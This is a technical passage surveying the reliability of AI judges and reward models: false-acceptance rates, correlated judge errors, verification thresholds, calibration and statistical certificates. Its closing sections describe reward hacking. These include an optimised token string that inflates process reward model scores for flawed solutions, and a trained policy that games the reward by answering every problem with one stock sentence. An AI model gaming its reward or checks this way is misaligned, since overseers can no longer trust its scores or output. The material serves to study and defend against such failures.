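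Forty-eight proofs of six problems are too few to make much of the gap between just under 0.70 and 0.76. The 0.53 matters more, because nobody has a marking scheme for a new theorem. Most of the judges examined in detail also gave marks that were too high. On average, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave 1.35 points too many and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many, though DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.69 too few. Ospanov and colleagues made the grades more accurate by having the judge argue for each of the eight possible marks, then rate how fair each argument was. This raised Gemini's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 and reduced its average overmarking to about a third of a point. The method needs a reference solution, so it doesn't help where the judges did worst.

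All of these results are for mathematics, where experts can usually settle whether a proof works. The false-acceptance rate is hard to define for an essay or a research plan, because two competent readers may disagree about whether the work is wrong. Researchers often measure how well a judge agrees with people's preferences instead, but those preferences can be mistaken.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

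Even when a problem has a known answer, a solution that reaches it can contain wrong steps, and this happens more often as problems get harder. ProcessBench found wrong steps in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, 32.2% on OlympiadBench, which is harder, and 51.8% on the hardest set. The rate rose with difficulty for all the models that had written the solutions.

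The study of miracle steps by Mang and colleagues looked at what goes wrong in such solutions. They took 170 problems from four benchmarks and had a small Qwen model, trained only on whether its final answers were right, solve each one four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways in which bad reasoning had reached good answers. Four doctoral students then went through the solutions, decided which were unsound and sorted these into the types on the list, describing any that didn't fit. The final list has six types:

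| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims the rule holds for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes down the right result after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
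| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These flaws differ a lot in seriousness. Many mathematicians would forgive the missing check on x, which is the most common flaw, but few would forgive a miracle step. So any overall rate of "unsound reasoning" depends on how strict the reader is.

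One of the coincidences came from a problem in which each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model undid the three operations one at a time but counted each as a whole round, so it went back only two rounds instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still correct because any even number of rounds returns a point to where it was. The model didn't mention this in its solution, and the same method would have failed on a process that didn't repeat.

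Mang and colleagues also had people check solutions from a second version of the model, which they had trained on scores for its reasoning. Their tables cover 859 right-answer solutions from the two versions, and people judged about 35% of these unsound. The share was 14% on problems from MATH and 53% on those from OlympiadBench. On the 32 questions that had caught out the small model, the team found 8 flawed solutions among Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 right answers, 11 among Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 among o4-mini's 25, compared with GPT-5's 4. (o4-mini writes so tersely that some of its "flaws" may just be steps it left out.)

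In the same tables, Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed only 9 of the 304 unsound solutions when given the reference answer and a description of the six types, a false-acceptance rate of 3%. About 2% of the solutions it accepted were unsound. However, it also rejected 93 of the 555 sound solutions. By these counts, about a quarter of its accusations were spurious, although the paper says it makes very few spurious accusations. The true false-acceptance rate may also be higher than 3%, because the people whose verdicts Gemini was measured against were allowed to consult language models.

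A smaller reward model did less well. The team trained it to mark solutions out of 10 using a marking scheme written for each problem. Of the solutions it gave full marks, 17.6% were unsound, compared with 98.2% of those it gave 0.

The results are similar when steps are counted instead of solutions. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right. Scoring only the final answer rewards those wrong steps and penalises those right ones.

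### Do several agreeing judges add evidence?

Accepting only the answers that two judges both accept removes fewer wrong answers when the judges tend to make the same errors. If each judge accepts 20% of wrong answers, the first accepts 20 out of 100. If the second judge's errors are independent of the first's, it accepts 4 of those 20 and rejects 16. If it tends to accept the same wrong answers as the first, it might accept 12 of the 20 and reject only 8, even though its overall false-acceptance rate is still 20%.

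Language models used as judges are likely to miss some of the same errors, because developers train them on much the same text in much the same way. Some errors are also harder to see than others, so even two judges with nothing in common would tend to catch the blatant ones and miss the subtle ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the overlap for ten judges in September. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. The 60% in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.21, two judges that each accept 20% of wrong answers would both accept about 7% of them instead of 4%.

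That may not sound too bad, but correlation hurts more as the panel grows. If every pair of $n$ judges has error correlation $\rho$, the panel carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For ten judges and a correlation of 0.21 this gives 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. However many judges one adds, it never goes above $1/\rho$, or about 4.8.

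Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence between the errors of accurate frontier models than between those of their main panel, even when the models came from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, ignoring these shared errors made one system look significantly better when an analysis that accounted for them didn't support that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that its nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Going beyond five judges added almost nothing, and no way of weighting the votes could raise that number to three.

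Grayzel's experiment with cheap judges shows what this can mean in practice. The strictest rule passed a proof only if all three judges did, and on 1,000 proofs its precision was 0.855. In other words, human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three judges passed. Compare that with three independent judges who each accept 90% of right proofs and 20% of wrong ones. If half the proofs were right, only about 1% of those that passed all three would be wrong. To get one in seven from such judges, about 94% of the proofs would have to be wrong to start with. (Some of the gap may come from human graders who were stricter than the judges' instructions, which would also make the judges "err" together.)

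Agreement between judges is stronger evidence when they look for different things. Ospanov and colleagues asked the same model for a grade sixteen times with the same prompt. Taking the most common grade improved agreement with the experts by only about 5% over asking once, though they had set the models to vary little between runs. Naik and colleagues also used one model, but with eight different prompts, including one to check every step, one to check how each theorem was used, and one to attack the proof. They ran the general grading prompt five times and the seven specialised ones once each, and accepted a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts were favourable. On one benchmark this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, level with the frontier models or slightly better. In an earlier set of prompts, which the team had tuned only to find errors, one pair of prompts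 disagreed on 51% of the problems.

A judge's errors can also overlap with those of the policy it is judging, which is worse because the judge then misses the mistakes it is supposed to catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models mark each other's answers on HELM, a collection of standard benchmarks. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. The effect was particularly strong for models from the judge's own company or family. This can happen without favouritism, so hiding which model wrote an answer wouldn't fix it. The paper recommends measuring the error separately for each pair of judge and judged model, using questions with known answers.

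## When is a score enough to accept an answer unchecked?

Someone can accept an answer with a score of 0.93, discard it or get a strong check, such as an expert's reading. Kiyani and colleagues work out which option leads to the smallest loss when the loss from each kind of mistake is known.

### Two thresholds

Let a strong check cost 1, and let $b$ be the share of answers that are wrong. The cost of a decision rule is then

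$$P(\text{check}) + \lambda_1\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) + \lambda_2\,P(\text{reject} \mid \text{right}),$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the penalty for false acceptance and $\lambda_2$ the penalty for false rejection. Suppose that 30% of answers are wrong, $\lambda_1$ is 3 and $\lambda_2$ is 7. The penalty of 3 applies to a rate among wrong answers only, and these are 30% of the total, so each wrongly accepted answer costs 3/0.3, or 10 checks. Each wrongly rejected answer costs 7/0.7, which is also 10 checks.

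If the score $w$ is calibrated, an answer scored 0.8 has an 80% chance of being right. The expected loss is then $10(1-w)$ for accepting an answer and $10w$ for rejecting it, while the loss for checking it is always 1.

| Score | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.80 | 2 | 8 | 1 | Check |
| 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 1 | Check |
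| 0.04 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 1 | Reject |

Accepting is cheaper than checking when $\frac{\lambda_1}{b}(1-w) < 1$, and rejecting is cheaper when $\frac{\lambda_2}{1-b}w < 1$. Solving for $w$ gives the two thresholds:

$$t_{\text{high}} = 1 - \frac{b}{\lambda_1} = 1 - \frac{0.3}{3} = 0.9, \qquad t_{\text{low}} = \frac{1-b}{\lambda_2} = \frac{0.7}{7} = 0.1.$$

So the best rule is to accept answers that score above 0.9, reject those below 0.1 and check the rest. Higher stakes move the thresholds. If a wrong acceptance were as bad as having to do 100 checks instead of 10, the user should accept only above 0.99. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an answer are each less bad than having to do two checks, checking is never worthwhile, because even at a score of 0.5 the expected loss from guessing is less than the effort of one check.

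Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. A reward model that gave every answer 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated here, since 70% of the answers are right, but the user would have to check every one. A model that gave 0.95 to about 72% of answers and 0.05 to the rest could be just as well calibrated, but the user would never need to check, and the average loss would be half that of checking every answer. Kiyani and colleagues use the term "sharpness" for how often scores are close to 0 or 1.

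Scores tend to be less sharp, meaning closer to 0.5, on hard problems, where sharp scores would help most. When the language model DeepSeek-Chat scored solutions to problems from MATH, its scores on fairly easy problems (level 2 of 5) were on average 0.467 away from 0.5, where the largest possible distance is 0.5. On the hardest problems, the average distance fell to 0.358, and the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped much more.

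### Selective Strong Verification

The thresholds above are only right if the scores are calibrated, and nobody can assume that for a new reward model on new problems. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that finds its thresholds as it goes. The user chooses a maximum false-acceptance rate $\alpha$ and a maximum false-rejection rate $\beta$. For each answer, the algorithm does the following:

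1. It gets a score from the weak check.
2. If the score lies between the two current thresholds, it sends the answer to the strong check.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, it usually accepts the answer unchecked, but with a small probability it sends it to the strong check anyway. It treats scores below the lower threshold in the same way, except that it usually rejects.
4. Whenever it has used the strong check, it follows that verdict and then adjusts the thresholds.

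When the strong check finds a wrong answer, the upper threshold $\tau$ changes to

$$\tau + \eta\,\frac{\mathbb{1}[w > \tau] - \alpha}{q}.$$

The bracket is 1 if the answer's score was above the threshold and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments, and $q$ is the probability that the algorithm checks this answer. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05, $\eta$ is 0.01, and the algorithm checks one in ten of the answers it would otherwise accept. If one of those checks finds a wrong answer, the threshold rises by 0.01 × 0.95/0.1, or 0.095, for example from 0.80 to 0.895. A wrong answer in the middle region, where $q$ is 1, lowers it by only 0.0005. Dividing by $q$ makes up for the nine in ten wrong answers above the threshold that the algorithm accepts without checking. The rises and falls balance when 5% of all wrong answers score above the threshold, which is the target. Right answers adjust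 the lower threshold by a similar formula.

The random checks in step 3 are the only way to detect wrong answers that the algorithm has accepted, though they look wasteful because they fall on answers where its confidence is already high. Without them, if the threshold were too low, nearly every answer would pass, hardly any strong checks would take place, and the threshold would stay too low.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) shows how a selective system can miss errors. The system extracts claims from a model's chemistry answers, tests them against databases and physical laws, and asks the model to correct only the claims that fail. This cut the error rate for molecular formulas from 22% to 4%. Models corrected 80–97% of the errors it flagged. But 59% of one model's figures for formation energy (the energy change when a compound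 forms from its elements) were wrong, and the system caught none of 57 errors, so the figures didn't improve.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that their algorithm keeps the false-acceptance rate close to the target without any assumption about the problems, the policy or the quality of the scores. "Close" depends on how many wrong answers have come through. After $N$ of them, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the rate is at most

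$$\alpha + \frac{1 + 2\eta/q}{\eta N} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{Nq}} + \frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{3Nq},$$

where $q$ is now the smallest probability of a check. With the settings above and 95% confidence, 1,000 wrong answers guarantee only that the rate is below about 48%, which is close to useless for a target of 5%. After 100,000 the bound is about 8%. In practice the algorithm did far better than its guarantee, and with a 5% target the measured false-acceptance rates on MATH were between 4.7% and 5.3%.

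The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write the answers. On the hardest MATH problems it solved 63.5% when the strong check examined every attempt, at 2.8 checks per problem. The selective algorithm reached 60% with 2 checks. In the other test the model filled in 4×4 Sudoku grids one digit at a time, and a program that knew the solution served as the strong check:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
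|---|---|---|
| Check every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Selective, both error targets 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Selective, both error targets 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Selective, both error targets 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| No strong checks | 33.6% | 0 |

With a 5% target, the algorithm saved about three-fifths of the checks and lost two percentage points. The saving on hard mathematics was much smaller, as one would expect from the vaguer scores. The strong check on MATH was weaker than its name suggests, since GPT-4o only compared the final answer with a reference answer. The guarantee applies to the average over the whole stream of answers. The false-acceptance rate can be 5% overall but much higher on one kind of problem, because the algorithm uses only the score and not what the problem is about.

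### What the guarantee means for an accepted answer

The algorithm limits the false-acceptance rate, but the error among accepted still depends on the base rate. GPT-4o-mini got 7.8% of the level 2 problems wrong and 52.1% of the level 5 problems. Suppose that at both levels the algorithm accepts 5% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones without a check. The error among these accepted answers is

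$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.078}{0.05 \times 0.078 + 0.6 \times 0.922} \approx 0.7\%$$

at level 2. The same calculation gives 8.3% at level 5. If the scores for hard problems are so vague that only 20% of right answers pass unchecked, the error rises to 21%, although the algorithm has kept exactly to its 5% target. Nothing in the guarantee prevents this, because the algorithm may send any number of right answers to the strong check.

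The picture is better if one counts all accepted answers, including those that passed the strong check. With both targets at 5%, at least 95% of right answers end up accepted one way or the other. At level 5 the error among all accepted answers is then at most

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.521}{0.05 \times 0.521 + 0.95 \times 0.479} \approx 5.4\%.$$

This is the relevant figure for a company that wants to know how good its output is overall. A user who knows that nobody checked a particular answer should use the 8% or 21%.

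To keep the error among unchecked answers to $e$, the false-acceptance rate has to be at most $\frac{e\,a\,(1-b)}{(1-e)\,b}$, where $a$ is the share of right answers accepted unchecked. If $e$ is 1% and $a$ is 60%, the limit at level 5 is about 0.56%, about a ninth of the 5% target.

### Turning scores into probabilities

With calibrated scores there would be no need for this conversion, because an answer scored 0.95 would have a 5% chance of being wrong whatever the base rate. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested how far process reward models are from this. They compared the scores for partial solutions with Monte Carlo estimates of the policy's chance of success. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions with similar scores and averages the gap between the mean score and the actual success rate. Most of their tests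 used a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from Qwen. Here are the errors for three of the six policies, before and after recalibration:

| Policy | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME 2024–25, before | AIME 2024–25, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Nearly all of the error on the AIME problems was overestimation. The gap of 0.51 means the scores typically overstated the chance of success by about 50 percentage points.

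The reward model looks overconfident partly because Qwen trained it to judge whether steps are correct, not whether a policy will finish the problem. A policy that starts a competition problem correctly may still be very unlikely to finish it, so even perfectly accurate step scores would look overconfident in this test. The reward model also has no information about which policy will continue the solution, so it can't adjust its score for how strong that policy is.

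To recalibrate the scores, Park and colleagues replaced the reward model's final layer and trained it on 500 problems from MATH, using the success rates of the policy in question. Instead of one number, the new layer predicts several quantiles, including the median and a cautious lower estimate, the 10% quantile. For the 10% quantile, training penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an equal underestimate, so the best prediction is low enough that the true success rate exceeds it about 90% of the time.

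Simpler methods stretch or shift all scores by the same rule, so a score of 0.8 always becomes, say, 0.6. They worked for some weak policies but typically failed on AIME, where a score of 0.8 means something different than it does on easier problems.

The calibration error of 0.004 in the table is weaker evidence of good calibration than it appears. Llama-3.2-1B solves about 0.4% of the AIME problems, so a model that always predicted failure would have almost no calibration error. Park and colleagues warn that a predictor can do well on this kind of measure by always returning the average. When they weighted every score range equally, the recalibrated error for Llama-3.2-1B was 0.13.

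Overconfident scores can make a system stop after too few attempts. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of success, $\ln(1-C)/\ln(1-p)$ attempts are enough to get at least one right answer with probability $C$. For 99%, that is 7 attempts when $p$ is 0.5 but 44 when $p$ is 0.1. With the original scores, the system usually made only one attempt, and Llama-3.1-8B got 47% of MATH500 right, compared with 64% for a fixed 64 attempts. With the recalibrated scores, it got 62% right using about 23 attempts on average. On AIME, the recalibrated system used nearly all 64 attempts, so it saved very little.

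In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) replaced quantile regression with a method based on optimal transport, a technique for mapping one probability distribution onto another. The method guarantees that predicted quantiles are in order, so the 10% quantile can't exceed the median. It improved calibration substantially over quantile regression, but only for reward models that already ranked solutions reliably. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (October 2026) also measures overestimation against the success rates of sampled continuations. A well-calibrated score of this kind is the probability that the final answer is right, not that the reasoning is sound.

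*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that reward models trained on people's preferences need even more work because their training depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 3.2 and 1.7 mean the model prefers the first response, and adding 100 to both would change nothing. A developer can fit a curve from such scores to observed frequencies, but the fit becomes outdated when further training changes the policy's answers.

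A calibration guarantee also may not limit how often wrong answers get high scores. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) study AI judges that mark a response against a list of yes-or-no criteria. They ask the judge about each criterion in six wordings and give its verdict more weight if the answers agree. Their theorem limits how often a correct verdict gets a low weight, but not how often a wrong verdict gets a high one. Under their formula, a wrong verdict gets the maximum weight if the judge repeats it for all six wordings. The method improved agreement with human preferences, but a high weight doesn't justify accepting a verdict unchecked.

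### Certificates for a fixed threshold

A statistical certificate is meant to limit the share of wrong answers among those accepted. The user labels a sample of answers as right or wrong, looks for a score threshold above which errors are rare, and gets a guarantee for future answers of the same kind. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, October 2026) tested what such certificates achieve when labels are scarce. Balaji used seven open models with between 0.8 and 8 billion parameters, mostly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. He had 67 to 158 labelled problems per model for setting the threshold, about as many as an expert might mark by hand.

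The scores came from five small classifiers instead of full reward models. One used the probabilities that the model had assigned to its own words. Another was a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and this did best. The standard certificate works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled answers by score.
2. At each of up to 20 possible thresholds, count the wrong answers above it.
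3. From that count, calculate an upper limit for the true error rate above the threshold.
4. Choose the lowest threshold whose upper limit doesn't exceed the target. If there is none, issue no certificate and accept nothing.

The upper limit in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard bound based on exact binomial probabilities. It explains why certificates need so many labels. Take a target of 10% and suppose that the true error rate above some threshold is exactly 10%. The chance of seeing no errors among $m$ answers is then $0.9^m$. Balaji allows the whole procedure a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate, and because it tries 20 thresholds, each gets a twentieth of that, or 0.005. So even a perfect record is convincing only if

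$$0.9^m \le 0.005, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.005}{\ln 0.9} \approx 50.3.$$

Certifying an error rate of at most 10% therefore takes at least 51 accepted answers, all of them correct. A 5% target takes at least 104, and by the same formula a 1% target takes 528. A single error raises the requirement. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, certifying the 10% target takes about 195. These counts include only accepted answers, so the user has to label more answers in total.

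Better models don't make certification easier. Qwen3-8B got about 9% of its answers wrong, and Balaji had 74 labelled problems for it. To certify an error rate of even 9%, the 58 highest-scoring answers had to include none of the roughly seven wrong ones. This rarely happened, because the classifiers' scores were only slightly better than chance at separating this model's right answers from its wrong ones.

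An alternative called conformal selection compares each new answer with the wrong answers in the labelled sample, and accepts it if it scores higher than nearly all of them. Having few wrong answers in the sample limits this method. With 25, the best a new answer can do is outscore them all, which a wrong answer would do with probability 1/26. For a 10% error target, the method then has to accept at least 1/(26 × 0.1), or 38.5%, of the new answers together, or none. In Balaji's tests, with the target set at each model's ordinary error rate, it accepted nothing about three-quarters of the time.

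### Valid certificates that are wrong when issued

A 90% guarantee sounds as if nine out of ten certificates must be right, but it means something weaker. Before anyone draws the labelled sample, the chance of ending up with a false certificate is at most 10%. Samples that lead to no certificate count as successes. If $P_{\text{issue}}$ is the probability that the procedure issues one, all that follows is

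$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{issued}) \le \frac{0.10}{P_{\text{issue}}}.$$

This bound is uninformative when a procedure issues certificates at most 10% of the time. In an extreme example from Balaji, a procedure ignores the data, accepting everything with probability 10% and nothing otherwise. Its guarantee is valid, but if the model's error rate is above the target, every certificate it issues is false.

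The standard certificate can come close to this. Balaji simulated scores for which he knew the true error rates. In a favourable setting, with good scores and a target of three-quarters of the ordinary error rate, the procedure issued a certificate for 56% of samples, and 0.3% of these certificates were wrong. In a harder setting, with a target of half the ordinary rate, it issued one for 0.4% of samples, and 69% of them were wrong. Most of the wrong certificates exceeded the target only slightly, typically by 4–12%. Even so, someone with one of these certificates couldn't rely on the 90%.

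On the real data, a target equal to the model's ordinary error rate is of little use, because accepting every answer would meet it. With the target set at three-quarters of that rate, the standard procedure issued a certificate about 10% of the time and accepted 5% of answers on average. In 15 of 21 combinations of model and classifier, it issued certificates so rarely that the bound above is uninformative.

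Balaji's improved procedure fixes its thresholds in advance using separate training data. It starts at a threshold that should accept enough answers for a certificate to be possible, then tests successively lower ones until one fails. The procedure can issue a false certificate only if the first threshold with too high an error rate passes its test, so each test can use the full 10% instead of a twentieth of it. This raised the share of answers accepted from 5% to 16%, and the procedure issued certificates 28% of the time. His simulations suggest that 500 labelled problems would be enough to accept half of the answers if a right answer outscored a wrong one 76% of the time, but that even 3,000 wouldn't be enough if that figure were 66%.

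### New tasks and best-of-N selection

All these guarantees assume that future answers resemble the labelled ones. Balaji tested what happens when they don't, using thresholds certified on GSM8K with the ordinary GSM8K error rate as the target. He applied them to the same models' answers on science, common-sense and logic benchmarks, giving 72 combinations of model, benchmark and classifier. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task's overall error rate was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. The typical error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the new task's overall error rate, so the threshold barely reduced errors. For example, OLMo-3-7B had a target of 34% and got 63% of the logic puzzles wrong. Among the answers accepted using the probe's scores, 62% were wrong.

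The certificate doesn't show this, because it depends only on the old labels. Selective Strong Verification handles this better because its random checks continue after the move and would raise the threshold, though only after it had accepted some wrong answers.

Best-of-N selection breaks the assumption even when the task stays the same. Balaji certified thresholds on ordinary answers from two models, then let each classifier pick the highest-scoring of 32 answers. When the probe chose among Qwen3-4B's answers, the error rate among accepted answers rose from about 9% to about 15%, or from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. The error rate also exceeded the target for both models when the selection used the model's own word probabilities. Of the four combinations of classifier and model with enough certificates to judge, only the probe on Qwen3.5-4B's answers stayed below the target, at 0.70 times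 the target without selection, 0.89 with eight answers and 0.69 with 32. A developer who only counted how often the procedure failed would have missed the problem, because the observed failure frequency stayed below 10% in every case. It stayed low because most samples produced no certificate and so accepted nothing.

A valid correction is to label answers that have gone through the same selection. This restored the guarantee, but in three of the four main cases the procedure then accepted at most 0.5% of answers. If a developer trains the policy on the scores, the labelled sample goes out of date with each round of training.

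Balaji's experiments are small. They use one set of grade-school problems for the certificates, only two models in the selection test, and no model above 8 billion parameters. Larger reward models may well separate right answers from wrong ones better, which would make certificates easier to get. The minimum of 51 would stay the same because it follows from the binomial formula.

The certificates also cover only final answers, because Balaji's labels record only whether those were right. If accepted solutions with right answers contain wrong steps as often as those that Zheng and colleagues' experts read, then at a certified error of 10%, about 13% of accepted solutions to grade-school problems would have a wrong answer or a wrong step, as would about 57% on the hardest set. Certifying the reasoning would require labels from people who had read every step. With three experts per solution,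 the 195 accepted solutions in the more realistic case would need nearly 600 expert readings.

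## Does a reward model stay reliable when a model is optimised against it?

A reward model's error rate on ordinary outputs measures its reliability before its scores are used to select outputs or train the policy. Best-of-N selection and training both favour wrong answers that the reward model overrates, which is also why Balaji's certificates stopped holding under selection. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising after the real quality has begun to fall.

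### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Agrawal and colleagues use a standard result for this case. The best possible policy gives an output $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r(y)$ is the score, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small $\beta$ means strong optimisation.

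Here is an invented example. A policy gets a problem right 30% of the time, and the reward model scores these answers 0.9. It scores nearly all wrong answers 0.1, but one output in a thousand is a wrong answer of an odd kind that it scores 1.0. The formula then gives:

| Penalty weight β | Average score | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 99% |
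| 0.02 | 0.93 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1% |

Optimisation works beautifully at first. Then the odd answers take over, because at $\beta = 0.01$ an advantage of 0.1 in the score multiplies an output's probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The average score gives no warning of this. Nor would an ordinary test, since the reward model overrates only one in 700 of the original wrong answers. (Real training may stop short of this optimum, and it can't reinforce an odd answer that the policy never happens to write.)

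Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a second learned reward model in place of people to provide the true score for comparison. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found a larger reward model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why policies end up producing outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. First, strong optimisation moves a policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. Second, a reward model gives some good and bad outputs the same score, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, and the fabricated one is usually easier to produce.

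### The ceiling on best-of-N selection

Agrawal and colleagues work out how far best-of-N selection can get with a reward model that simply accepts or rejects each answer. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that are right and $a$ the false-acceptance rate, and suppose for now that the reward model accepts every right answer. It then accepts a share $q = p + (1-p)a$ of all answers. Accepted answers tie, so the system picks one of them at random, and it is right with probability $p/q$. The chance that there is at least one accepted answer among $N$ is $1-(1-q)^N$. If there is none, every answer is wrong. The accuracy is therefore

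$$P_N = \left[1-(1-q)^N\right]\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,a}.$$

As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1, so the fraction is the ceiling. With $p = 0.3$ and $a = 0.2$, the ceiling is 0.3/0.44, or 68%. Four answers reach 61% and sixteen reach 68%, so sampling more than sixteen wastes computation. Lowering $a$ to 0.05 raises the ceiling to 90%.

False rejections do less harm if there are no false acceptances, because every accepted answer is then right and the system only needs to find one. If each answer has a $p = 0.3$ chance of being right, nine answers are enough for a 95% chance that at least one is accepted. If the reward model rejects half of the right answers, the same chance takes 19 answers.

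Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false rejections merely slow the search, but this holds only when $a$ is zero. If the reward model falsely rejects a share $b$ of the right answers, the ceiling becomes

$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)\,a}.$$

With $a = 0.2$, rejecting half of the right answers lowers the ceiling from 68% to 52%. None of the five models in the paper's comparison had a false-acceptance rate near zero.

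The derivation also assumes independent samples and the same error rates for every problem. The 68% applies to a single problem that the policy solves 30% of the time. For a set of problems that it solves 30% of the time on average, the figure is lower. In the extreme case where the policy always solves three problems in ten and never solves the others, selection can't raise the success rate above 30%.

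With graded scores, accuracy can fall as $N$ grows. In the invented example above, choosing among 10 answers gives a right one about 96% of the time. Among 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one is of the odd kind, and because such an answer is chosen whenever it appears, accuracy drops to 37%.

### Three attacks on process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues tested open process reward models from Skywork and Qwen under increasing pressure. They began with simple edits. GPT-4o rewrote solutions from ProcessBench in other words, made them longer or shorter, or changed the order within a step. This made almost no difference to the scores, which fell by at most 0.04 on average. Then it made edits that should have lowered the scores a lot:

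| Edit | Average change, Qwen (7B) | Average change, Skywork (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question put in its place | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The paper concludes that such models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That is too strong for Qwen's model, because a pure fluency detector would miss the mismatch between 8 miles in the question and 3 in the solution. Unrelated questions are still a weakness, but the paper is inconsistent about which model handles them worse. Its text states that Skywork's model reliably penalises them and Qwen's largely doesn't, while the averages in the table show the opposite.

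The second attack used an optimiser with access to the reward model's internals to search for a string of tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to AIME problems. The team then added the same string to eight flawed solutions from the following year's competition. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, a string of 100 tokens raised the average score on the new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The attack was much less effective against Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model, where the average rose from 0.32 to at most 0.39.

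Optimising against Qwen's model lowered its scores, from 0.66 to 0.44 on the original eight solutions and from 0.29 to 0.25 on the new ones. Tiwari and colleagues think this is because they took the lowest step score as the score of the whole solution, so raising one step's score doesn't help if another stays low. The search may also have been poor, because a string that had no effect on the reward model would have left the score on the original solutions at 0.66.

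In the third test nobody was trying to attack anything. The team trained a small Qwen policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, on AIME 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's scores. The training method, GRPO, has the policy write a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With Skywork's small model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen's model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. (The paper's headline result, scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combines these two runs.)

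The policy trained against Qwen's reward model had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no wrong step, so its lowest step score is very high. Qwen's reward model had resisted the optimised strings, yet it was the quickest to fail in training. A developer who had tested it only against the strings would have wrongly concluded that it was reliable.

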